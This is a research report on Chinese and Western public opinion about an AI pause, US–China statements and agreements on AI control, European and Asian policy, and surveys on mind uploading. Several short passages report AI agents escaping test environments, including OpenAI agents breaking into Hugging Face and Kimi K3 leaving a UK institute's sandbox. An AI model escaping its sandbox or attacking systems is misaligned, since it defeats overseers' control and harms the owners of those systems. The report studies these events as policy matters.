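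These two surveys are imperfect, but they show that optimism about AI does not rule out support for a pause. Of the 566 people in the 2023 survey, 86% expected large models to have a positive effect on society and 33% wanted a pause. Those groups must overlap by at least 19% of the sample, so more than half of the pause's supporters were optimists. Among the students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and by the same arithmetic at least two in five of those who supported a pause shared that view. Someone can like what AI does today and still want its makers to stop for six months before building something much stronger.

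Regulation was far more popular than a pause in both surveys. In the 2023 survey, 91% of respondents wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Among those who worked on such models, 81% wanted the framework and 46% opposed the pause. Among the students, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. American voters also preferred safety standards to a ban by a wide margin, so the two publics may have similar views on this point. About 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26% agreed.

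### One questionnaire for China, Taiwan and the West

Most comparisons between China and the West combine surveys with different wording. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) instead analyses a single survey. In January 2026, Ipsos put the researchers' questions to 9,000 people, an average of 1,000 in each of nine places: China, Taiwan, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland. Two of the three researchers work at bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation.

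The survey covered military AI and did not ask about a pause. Respondents judged six uses, which varied in whether they were lethal and in whether the AI advised a human, acted with a human's approval or acted by itself. In all nine places, people gave the least support to machines that kill without human control, and more to uses that were not lethal or left more of the decision to a human.

Differences between countries were moderate, which is surprising because the Chinese and American figures on AI's benefits are more than 40 points apart. People who differ greatly in their general enthusiasm for AI may still agree on specific limits. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to negotiate a common limit on AI, though the limit in this case concerns the old question of who may kill. Chinese respondents may also have been guarded with a pollster who asked about their country's armed forces.

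The individual-level results are less encouraging. The strongest predictor of support for military AI was believing in AI's benefits, followed by holding hawkish foreign policy views. Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw greater risks in AI to be less supportive, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that these people may see military AI as a strategic necessity. If that is right, warnings about powerful AI could lead some citizens to demand that their own country build it first.

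### Why Chinese answers are so positive

The students' optimism may partly reflect preference falsification, which means giving a public answer that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they found this difficult to control for. Their questionnaire was anonymous, but students had to supply the ID of their account on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to collect a payment of 3 to 20 yuan. When the students ranked the risks of AI, more of them put surveillance or loss of privacy first (27%) than any other risk. This was not the safest answer in a state that watches its citizens so closely, so the students cannot have answered every question out of fear.

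A list experiment could measure the problem better. Researchers show half of the respondents several harmless statements, and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, for instance that the government should halt the development of advanced AI. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on the sensitive one, but the difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with it. No such experiment on Chinese support for a pause seems to exist.

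National income, rather than Chinese politics, may explain part of the optimism. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?* reports that in an earlier round of Ipsos polling, people in every country with an income per head below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in most rich countries were cautious, with Singapore the main exception. Urban online panels could exaggerate this pattern, because internet users in poorer countries are less representative of the whole population.

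Another explanation is that AI already makes daily life easier. Morgan Stanley found that 80% of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54% of Americans. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Preference falsification is unlikely to have distorted these answers much, since few people have a political reason to lie about whether a chatbot saves them time. Panel bias is a bigger problem because pollsters recruit respondents online, where the heaviest users are.

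Using AI does not reliably make people enthusiastic about it, either. Indian employees are among the most frequent users of AI at work, yet between 2024 and 2025 nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country that Ipsos surveyed. *Across Generations in the Tech Race* (Shan and Chua, 2025) finds that young people in China are more cautious than their elders about what science and technology do for society, though young people usually adopt new technology first. They are still more positive than young people in the United States, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

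Trust in government could also explain the optimism. The communications firm Edelman found that 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. KPMG's summary suggests that this trust extends to AI and does not depend on knowing the rules. Of the Chinese respondents, 69% thought the safeguards were sufficient but only 49% were aware of any AI regulations or policies, so at least a fifth thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any such rules. Singapore is too rich to fit the income pattern, but it also supports this explanation. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share in its data, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest.

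The question about trust in the government is the one Chinese respondents have most reason to answer falsely, so the 86% should be treated as an upper limit. The trust may be real but lower than reported.

The Chinese may also have heard less about the danger. Only 17% of the students in the 2024 survey agreed that AI could threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed. When YouGov asked Americans a similar question in 2023, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity. However, both the students and the Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. Half of the students also expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, so many of them expected this without agreeing that AI could threaten the human race.

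China has some public debate about superintelligence, but it is limited. In February 2026, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, discussed superintelligence with Zeng Yi. Its subtitle was "Better slow than sorry". If most people never encounter arguments for caution, their lack of fear is sincere but untested. A list experiment would detect preference falsification, in which people hide opinions they hold, but it would miss the effect of a lack of debate, which keeps people from forming those opinions.

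Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that people in China take up AI quickly because they assume it is coming anyway, and that observers mistake this for optimism. In the late 1990s the Chinese state closed or restructured failing state enterprises under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million workers had lost their state-sector jobs by the end of 1999. In Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, nearly 1,700 lost theirs every day. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold in a decade. Nobody asked the workers of the north-east whether the reform should happen. In Qian's account, people learned from this that adaptation was the only permissible response to disruption.

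Xinhua's explanation is close to Qian's. Alongside practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards, it lists "a society accustomed to rapid change". But the state agency presents this as a strength, while Qian describes it as lasting harm.

Qian's argument is compatible with honest survey answers, because a clerk who sees no way to stop AI may sincerely prefer to think well of it. It also fits the 30% in the 2023 survey who thought that a pause would not work, and the more than 40% of Chinese respondents who told the Melbourne team that AI had increased their workload, stress and pressure. South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) describes a University College London survey that is harder to reconcile with the argument. Qian puts youth unemployment at close to 17%, and one would expect people who are adapting out of fear to admit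 some fear about jobs. Qian could reply that they have learned not to admit it, but then almost any answer would fit the theory.

A fairer test would compare regions. If memories of the layoffs shape attitudes to AI, people in Liaoning should sound more resigned than people in Guangdong, the southern province that contains the Pearl River Delta. A national average can't show this difference, especially one from a panel of city dwellers. The age difference that Shan and Chua found is compatible with Qian's account, because the young, who were more cautious, were not yet working in the 1990s. But Shan and Chua's data concern science and technology in general, and age groups differ in many other ways.

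These explanations have different implications for a pause. If people like AI because it is useful, a halt to frontier development would affect them little at first, since they would keep the tools they have. If they trust the government, they would probably accept its decision to join a moratorium as readily as they accept its decision to race. If Qian is right, an agreement that made AI's advance look avoidable might lead people to voice worries they now see no point in expressing.

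### India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the Gulf

No published national survey in any of these countries seems to include a question about an AI pause. The closest substitute is a question from a 2025 Ipsos survey for Google, which Stanford HAI also reprints. Ipsos asked whether AI policy should prioritize advancing science, medicine and other fields or protecting industries through regulation.

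| Public | Advancing science and medicine | Protecting industries |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70% | 30% |
| Japan | 67% | 33% |
| United Arab Emirates | 53% | 47% |
| United States | 53% | 44% |
| India | 46% | 54% |

The choice is about economic protection, so the figures do not measure fear of a catastrophe. An Indian who wants to protect call centres from automation may not object to a laboratory in California training a larger model. Still, the Indian result fits the other change in opinion there. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of Indians nervous about AI products rose by 14 points, while the share excited about them rose by only 2. India is the clearest case in Asia of a public that uses AI heavily and is growing uneasy about it.

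South Koreans and the Japanese, by contrast, favored advancing science by about two to one. More than 60% in each country expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, as did similar majorities in India and the UAE. But employees in Japan and South Korea reported some of the lowest employer support for learning to use AI, so part of this confidence may rest on little experience. Neither public seems to be pressing its government to restrict AI.

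Good figures for the Gulf exist only for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and they mostly concern AI at work. More than 80% of employees in each country said they regularly used AI at work, and trust in it was similarly high. Most residents of the UAE are foreign nationals, so a survey of employees there partly measures the opinions of Indians, Pakistanis and Filipinos. Neither the 2025 Ipsos survey nor the Melbourne study covered Qatar or Kuwait.

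Nor did either cover Russia, and no recent Russian figure seems to be comparable with the ones above.

Pew Research Center found distrust of both the United States and China in 25 countries, but more of China. A median of 27% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. People also trusted Chinese models less than American ones. Chen reports that in Public First's June 2026 survey, distrust of Chinese models exceeded trust by 8 points, while trust exceeded distrust by 16 points for American models and 22 points for Japanese models.

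### How far public opinion binds each government

Voters in the United States, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe can remove a government that ignores them, but they rarely do so over an issue that few of them rank among the most important. Even in the United States, only a small minority ranked AI that highly as of June 2026. For now, public opinion in these democracies probably limits how recklessly a government can be seen to act, but leaves politicians to choose between regulation and a pause. Indian opinion might become a stronger constraint if job losses follow the nervousness, though voters would be more likely to demand protection at home than a treaty.

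China's leaders face no competitive election, and the layoffs that Qian describes show how they can respond to discontent. The state set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to firms that hired laid-off workers and guaranteed city residents a minimum income. The money often did not arrive, and one official embezzled the subsidies of 556 workers. The government tried to make the reform less painful but never treated it as negotiable. A leadership that could impose mass unemployment on its industrial heartland could presumably impose a pause on a few AI companies, even if most people liked AI.

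The Chinese government's own account of history might be a bigger obstacle. For decades officials have summed up the lesson of China's colonial humiliation as "those who fall behind get beaten", a phrase Mao Zedong adapted from Stalin. A pause that kept the United States ahead would look like a decision to stay behind. The government would have to present the pause as equality with the United States or as a Chinese initiative, and it could probably persuade many people because it controls the main news media.

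The rulers of Russia and the Gulf monarchies have even less need to consult the public about AI. They could join a moratorium quickly and leave or cheat just as quickly, since no electorate would punish them for breaking a promise. The same is true of China. Other governments will therefore place little value on such a promise unless inspectors can verify compliance.

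## What governments have said about slowing AI

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to slow AI down. Both acknowledge AI's risks, and they began a formal dialogue about them in September 2026. But a government can fear AI and still refuse to slow it, or promise to keep AI under human control while its companies build stronger systems. Its statements about the danger, its statements about slowing down and its agreements are therefore separate pieces of evidence.

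### The United States

President Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He has less patience with people who warn of disaster. In mid-September he had posted about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it (Mint, 2026).

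Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, speaks more readily about risk. In a speech on 10 November, he said that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he told the broadcaster CNBC that attacks using AI came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). If he is right, the danger is a reason for the United States to keep developing AI. But he left out American systems. In July AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate.

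CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump rejected slowing AI at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He reasoned that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps two, and that a country in the lead does not open its work to its rival. At APEC he added that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology.

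Within a day Trump sounded more accommodating. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. On 20 November he told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Frudd, whose story first ran in *The Epoch Times*, gives no details of them, and the White House did not answer the newspaper's request for comment. Trump may have meant the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the same day.

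Trump's remarks can be reconciled because he objects to rules made by international bodies and rules that would make American companies lose their lead, and a deal he strikes with Xi in person need not involve either. He would probably object to a moratorium on financial grounds, however, because investors have valued AI companies on the assumption that their systems will keep improving.

At home, Trump's government has relied on persuasion. The accord he signed with leading AI companies at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, so it obliges none of them to slow down. Some members of Congress want much more. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She speaks for herself, and her party does not hold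 the presidency, but an American pause now has supporters in office.

### China

Chinese regulators have written about losing control of AI since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources for itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. According to CNA, an expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Mint reports that the 2026 update, released on 14 September, describes AI as increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive.

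Leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have expressed the same concern. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV's *Explained*. In November, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article on threats to human survival.

Regulators have also begun to write narrower rules. A policy of May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper behaviour. A mandatory national standard for agents is in preparation. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done something similar in July.

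In an essay in the CAC's magazine on the weekend of 12–13 September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's first concern is that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society, and his second is cyberattacks. A security minister can be expected to write about threats to the state, so the omission does not prove that Chinese leaders dismiss the risk of extinction. But it suggests that a warning about extinction would compete for their attention with dangers that worry them more.

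Amodei called for slower AI development on Saturday 12 September. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Taken literally, he was condemning a tone and a rivalry, and did not say whether slowing down would be wise.

State media were blunter. *China Daily* said Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were supporting moderation as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI.

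They had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the world, and that the United States should keep its export curbs on chips and take other measures to slow China down. His proposal must have looked to Beijing like a call to slow down from someone who wanted China to stay behind. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that analysts in Beijing still misread people like Amodei because they look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot and overlook sincere belief. Recognizing his sincerity might not reassure Beijing much, however, because he believes that democracies should stay ahead of China.

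The suspicion extends beyond officials. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in a September post that if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would still advance. A moratorium that bound every developer would answer that argument, but it might not answer his other one, that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk reports that the post stayed online and that the state-owned outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically. Censors could have removed it, so they presumably saw nothing in it that contradicted official policy.

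China's policy is to speed up AI. Since early 2026 the government has pushed companies to bring AI into every industry. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, officials pressed Chinese developers to match it, and in August the company Z.AI said it had. Z.AI's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and invest heavily in what he called "extreme safety governance".

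The Chinese state has nevertheless made AI companies wait before. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and released many of them after the rules took effect that August. This is good evidence that Beijing could enforce a delay if it wanted one. But the companies only delayed releasing products. They presumably kept training their models in the meantime, which a pause would forbid.

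### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Most of what the US and Chinese governments have agreed comes from Xi's visit to Washington in September and Trump's visit to Shenzhen in November. Their accounts of what they agreed do not fully match.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, within the trade talks | Whether it can decide anything |
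| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A communication mechanism for AI-related incidents | Who staffs it and what happens after an alert |
| Testing | Exchange of good practice on testing models before release | No matching statement reported | Whether failing a test would have consequences |
| Military AI | Humans take part in all military decisions, and AI takes no major military action on its own | AI should remain under human control | What counts as a major action or as taking part |
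| Regulation | "Joint guardrails" | No matching statement reported | What the guardrails are |

The dialogue began as part of a negotiation about tariffs. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry says that the first session took place during the eighth round of trade talks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, names the chairs as Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and reports that the governments scheduled the next session for 27 November. Because both chairs are economic officials, it is easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on trade, but a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, could also delay talks about runaway AI agents.

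After the September summit, the White House announced the dialogue in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet mentions only an exchange of views and the incident channel. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would answer a message on that channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the arrangement as containing no commitment to slow AI development.

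The announcement on military AI is less well supported. Bessent made it in a television interview, and VOA reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more than that agreement, and Beijing has not confirmed the additional parts.

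An earlier disagreement is a reason to treat American accounts of these talks with care. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked, said it respected "the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further. The White House had reported a polite response as an agreement. It may have done something similar with the "joint guardrails", for which Trump's word is so far the only evidence.

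### Why agreeing on control is not agreeing to pause

When Trump and Xi speak of human control, they are talking about how people should use AI systems, whereas a pause concerns whether anyone should build the next one. A general could follow a rule to approve every strike while using a far more capable system than last year's.

Wanting to keep AI under control would lead a government to pause only if it also believed, as advocates of a pause do, that its developers could not control stronger systems. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, so they pursue control through standards, security assessments and outside tests. Bessent told CNBC that keeping a human involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In Carlsmith's terms, the American and Chinese governments both say they will widen the range of AI that people can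 use safely, but neither has promised to restrain development of the most advanced systems.

The promise also required little of either government, because neither army is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own. A moratorium, by contrast, would require both governments to leave expensive data centres underused and to tell their most valuable companies to stop their main work. Their agreement to the promise is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a moratorium.

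Checking compliance would also be different. Inspectors enforcing a moratorium could count chips and measure data centres' electricity use. To confirm that humans control military AI, inspectors would have to watch officers at work in a command post, which no army would allow. Even then, an officer might approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could slip into this habit under wartime pressure unless the rules name the decisions humans must make. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

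The exchange on testing is the item under discussion that comes closest to a pause. If the two governments went from comparing their tests to requiring every new model to pass one, a developer whose model failed would have to delay its release. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business magazine *Caixin*, argues that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. But a condition on release would not restrict training, so a company could keep a model that failed the test and use it internally to help build a stronger one.

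Agreement on control could still make a pause easier to reach. Both leaders have already said that developers must not lose control of a system. If a warning came through the incident channel that a developer had done so and could not regain control, neither leader could easily dismiss it as only the other country's concern. The channel would also give each side some evidence about accidents in the other's laboratories, which they otherwise learn about from press reports and espionage.

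### Europe

European governments have signed strong warnings about the dangers of AI. In the Bletchley Declaration, arranged by the United Kingdom in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or not. The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also signed, but Russia did not. The signatories promised to cooperate on research and safety policy but did not promise to slow AI development.

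The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a text that came closer to a conditional halt. The British and South Korean governments announced commitments by 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.AI. Each company promised to define thresholds of unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies set their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. Still, the promise is useful to negotiators because a leading Chinese developer accepted the principle in the same words as its American rivals.

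The European Union has gone further than either superpower in law. The preamble to its 2024 AI Act lists problems of control and models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable systems. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce such risks, and it lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The Commission could therefore keep a dangerous American model away from European customers, but it could not stop American laboratories from training more.

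The Commission also wants Europe to catch up. In February 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe had lost the AI race and announced a plan to raise €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. A pause would keep Europe in third place or lower just as it began to spend. But it would also stop the leaders from drawing further ahead, so a European government that doubted the plan would work might find one attractive. No European leader seems to have made that argument openly, perhaps because it would mean admitting doubts about the plan.

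In November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing. The Egyptian outlet El Balad, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that both ministers backed international governance of military AI, a role for the United Nations and continued talks on export controls. Berendsen also said that the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, should decide its own export controls, and that an American bill to tighten restrictions on chip-making equipment for China should not pass.

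His resistance would complicate any plan to enforce a moratorium by cutting off equipment. But he was objecting to an American law aimed at China, and the same objection would not apply to an agreement that China had signed and the Netherlands had helped write. ASML would still lose sales under such an agreement.

Britain has moved away from the language of Bletchley. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, saying that it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Britain's AI Security Institute remains one of the main sources of public evidence about dangerous AI behaviour. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got out of one of the institute's test environments, according to researchers cited by CNA. The institute can alert other governments to such behaviour, but Britain cannot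 stop an American or Chinese developer.

### India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the Gulf

India's official guidelines of November 2025 come close to rejecting a pause in principle. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution when other things are equal. This leaves some room for a pause, since other things might not be equal if a catastrophe were likely. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, describes a similar preference for flexible governance suited to local needs over strict, uniform international rules. The Indian government has also set aside about 104 billion rupees for computing capacity, training and other parts of its national AI programme.

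Japan and South Korea have both passed laws on AI, and both want to expand its development and use. Japan's 2025 law promotes research and use, and relies on guidance instead of fines. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, is somewhat stricter and requires developers to manage the safety risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. But the government also aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and the country's memory-chip companies profit from new data centres.

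The Gulf states have staked even more on AI expansion. The UAE's national strategy is to become a world leader in AI by 2031. By signing the Bletchley Declaration, both the UAE and Saudi Arabia accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but a halt on training would threaten the data centres they are paying for. They might be more willing to accept a halt that let those centres keep running existing models for customers.

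Vladimir Putin told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in February 2024 that nobody could stop research on AI or genetics now, any more than people could once have stopped gunpowder. He added that countries would reach an international agreement to regulate AI once they understood the threat from its uncontrolled development, as they had with nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi and Putin together in November 2026, but the reported understandings on AI were between Trump and Xi.

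### How far these are bargaining positions

Trump and *Global Times* object to two different pauses. Trump argues that slowing American AI would help China, which would be true if only the United States slowed down. *Global Times* argues that a slowdown would preserve American dominance, as it would if both countries stopped where they are. Neither has publicly responded to a proposal that would halt both countries equally, with inspectors and some compensation for the country behind. Their objections are therefore weaker evidence about a negotiated moratorium than they appear.

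Beijing has hinted at what it would want in return for limiting AI. In an editorial on 12 November, *China Daily* welcomed dialogue on AI but accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Xi made a similar point in July, when he followed his remark about human control with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese negotiators would probably ask for access to chips before agreeing to any limit on development. That request would be hard to grant because the chips would also make it easier for China to break the agreement.

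The United States is moving in the other direction. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury therefore leads the talks on shared risks and also helped write the restriction that China most resents. The restriction could be a bargaining chip, but Bessent presented it as a way to protect the American lead. He also said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to develop its own. If he is right, access to American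 chips is worth less to Beijing each year, and Washington has limited time to trade it.

Some of these statements are more believable than others. Trump's remarks to reporters did not commit him to anything, and he can reverse them within a day. The Chinese foreign ministry was replying to an American critic in front of the world's press, so it was unlikely to concede a point. The CAC's rules on AI agents are better evidence of what officials fear, because they apply to Chinese companies and impose costs on them. Both countries have also put money into faster development, a more expensive commitment than any of these, and that spending is consistent with what their leaders say about slowing down.

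Both governments seem sincere in refusing to slow down alone. It is much less certain that they would refuse to slow down together, because in public each has been responding to proposals that it believes would favour the other. Trump's change of tone on regulation in November suggests that he is open to some agreement with Xi, but his condition about trillions of dollars makes it unlikely that he means a halt.

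### Brain emulation

None of the official remarks reported here connects AI safety with brain emulation. Governments that have not agreed to pause AI development have little reason to discuss the purpose of a pause.

Governments' existing promises would still complicate an AI pause intended for mind uploading. Trump and Xi want AI to stay under human control, so they would have to decide whether an emulated scientist supervising an AI system counts as a human in control or as another machine that needs supervision. The answer would matter immediately for Bessent's rule on military decisions, because a fast-thinking emulated officer could satisfy the rule's wording while removing the delay that a living officer brings.

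## Surveys and experiments on mind uploading

Governments have said too little about brain emulation to show what they or their citizens think of it. Since 2018, a few research teams have asked roughly 3,000 people about mind uploading. Most read or watched a story in which uploading works, then judged the character who did it or imagined being uploaded themselves. Only one team recruited a nationally representative sample, from the United States.

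### Purity, disgust and science fiction

The earliest experiments come from the University of Helsinki. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people a story adapted from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the story, a scientist sends tiny machines into his own brain, where they replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. When they finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Respondents answered questions on seven-point scales, such as whether he had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment, and the team averaged the ratings into one score.

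The 952 people came from four samples. The first was 268 US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The other three were Finnish: 160 visitors to a public library near Helsinki, another 221 visitors to the same library, and 303 university students who answered online.

In all four samples, people who valued moral purity, for instance by considering chastity an important virtue, disapproved more of the scientist, and science fiction fans approved more. Among the Americans, each extra point on the purity scale went with a quarter of a point more disapproval, and each extra point on the science fiction scale with a tenth of a point less. In the Finnish samples, the figures were 0.14 to 0.27 for purity and 0.21 to 0.29 for science fiction. The measures in the team's final analyses explained about a third of the variation in approval among the library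 visitors, a fifth among the Americans and 9% among the students.

In the last two samples, people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also disapproved more, while sensitivity to dirt and germs made no difference. Few respondents were strongly disgusted by the story itself. Average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were ranged from 2.7 to 2.9 out of 7.

In the first library study, approval was about the same whether the scientist's mind moved into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. In the second, whether his heart stopped or kept beating had no detectable effect. The team concluded that people object to the transfer of the mind and care little about where it goes. But only about 40 people read each version in the first study, so the team could have missed all but a large difference.

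The findings on religion are more complicated than later summaries suggest. Religious Americans disapproved of mind uploading more than other Americans, even when the team compared people with similar views on purity. Religious Finns also disapproved more than other Finns, but the difference disappeared once the team accounted for attitudes to purity and authority. So religion may influence disapproval through general moral attitudes in Finland and partly through something else in the United States.

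The evidence on fear of death is weaker. In the second library study, people with a greater fear of death approved of uploading slightly more, but the link was no longer statistically reliable once the analysis included sexual disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and infer that people see uploading as a way to extend life. However, they describe higher scores on the suicide questionnaire as meaning greater acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, the result is the reverse of what they report, and people who accept suicide were more accepting of uploading.

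### Ruthlessness and belief in an afterlife

Some AI safety researchers worry that uploading would attract ruthless people who want the power it might bring. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The dark path to eternal life* with 1,007 native English speakers recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The participants filled in personality questionnaires, judged 12 moral dilemmas about harming one person to save others, and read nearly the same story about the scientist.

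Approval of uploading had a correlation of 0.18 with Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people for one's own advantage. Machiavellianism therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval, so it would be a poor way to guess any one person's view. Approval correlated more strongly with utilitarian answers to the dilemmas (0.26) and most strongly with sexual disgust (−0.32). Conservatives were somewhat more opposed than liberals.

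Before collecting the data, the team had registered a prediction that psychopathy, not Machiavellianism, would be associated with greater approval. That association disappeared after a small change to the statistical model, and the team then tried Machiavellianism instead. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the Machiavellianism result to the preregistered model. The result also concerns approval of a fictional scientist, and a manipulative person could approve of him without wanting to be uploaded.

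*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) reports the same 1,007 people's answers to further questions, so it doesn't independently confirm the 2021 study. The researchers grouped participants by what they thought happens to the "conscious personality" at death and compared the groups' approval of the scientist on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Belief about the conscious personality | People | Average approval | 95% confidence interval |
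|---|---|---|---|
| It ends when the body dies | 298 | 4.58 | 4.41–4.74 |
| Completely uncertain | 369 | 4.21 | 4.07–4.36 |
| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 | 3.75–4.06 |

Believers approved least, but on average they were neutral, scoring almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, while non-believers were mildly favourable. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the 0.67-point gap is a little under half a standard deviation, so approval varied a good deal among people who shared a belief about death.

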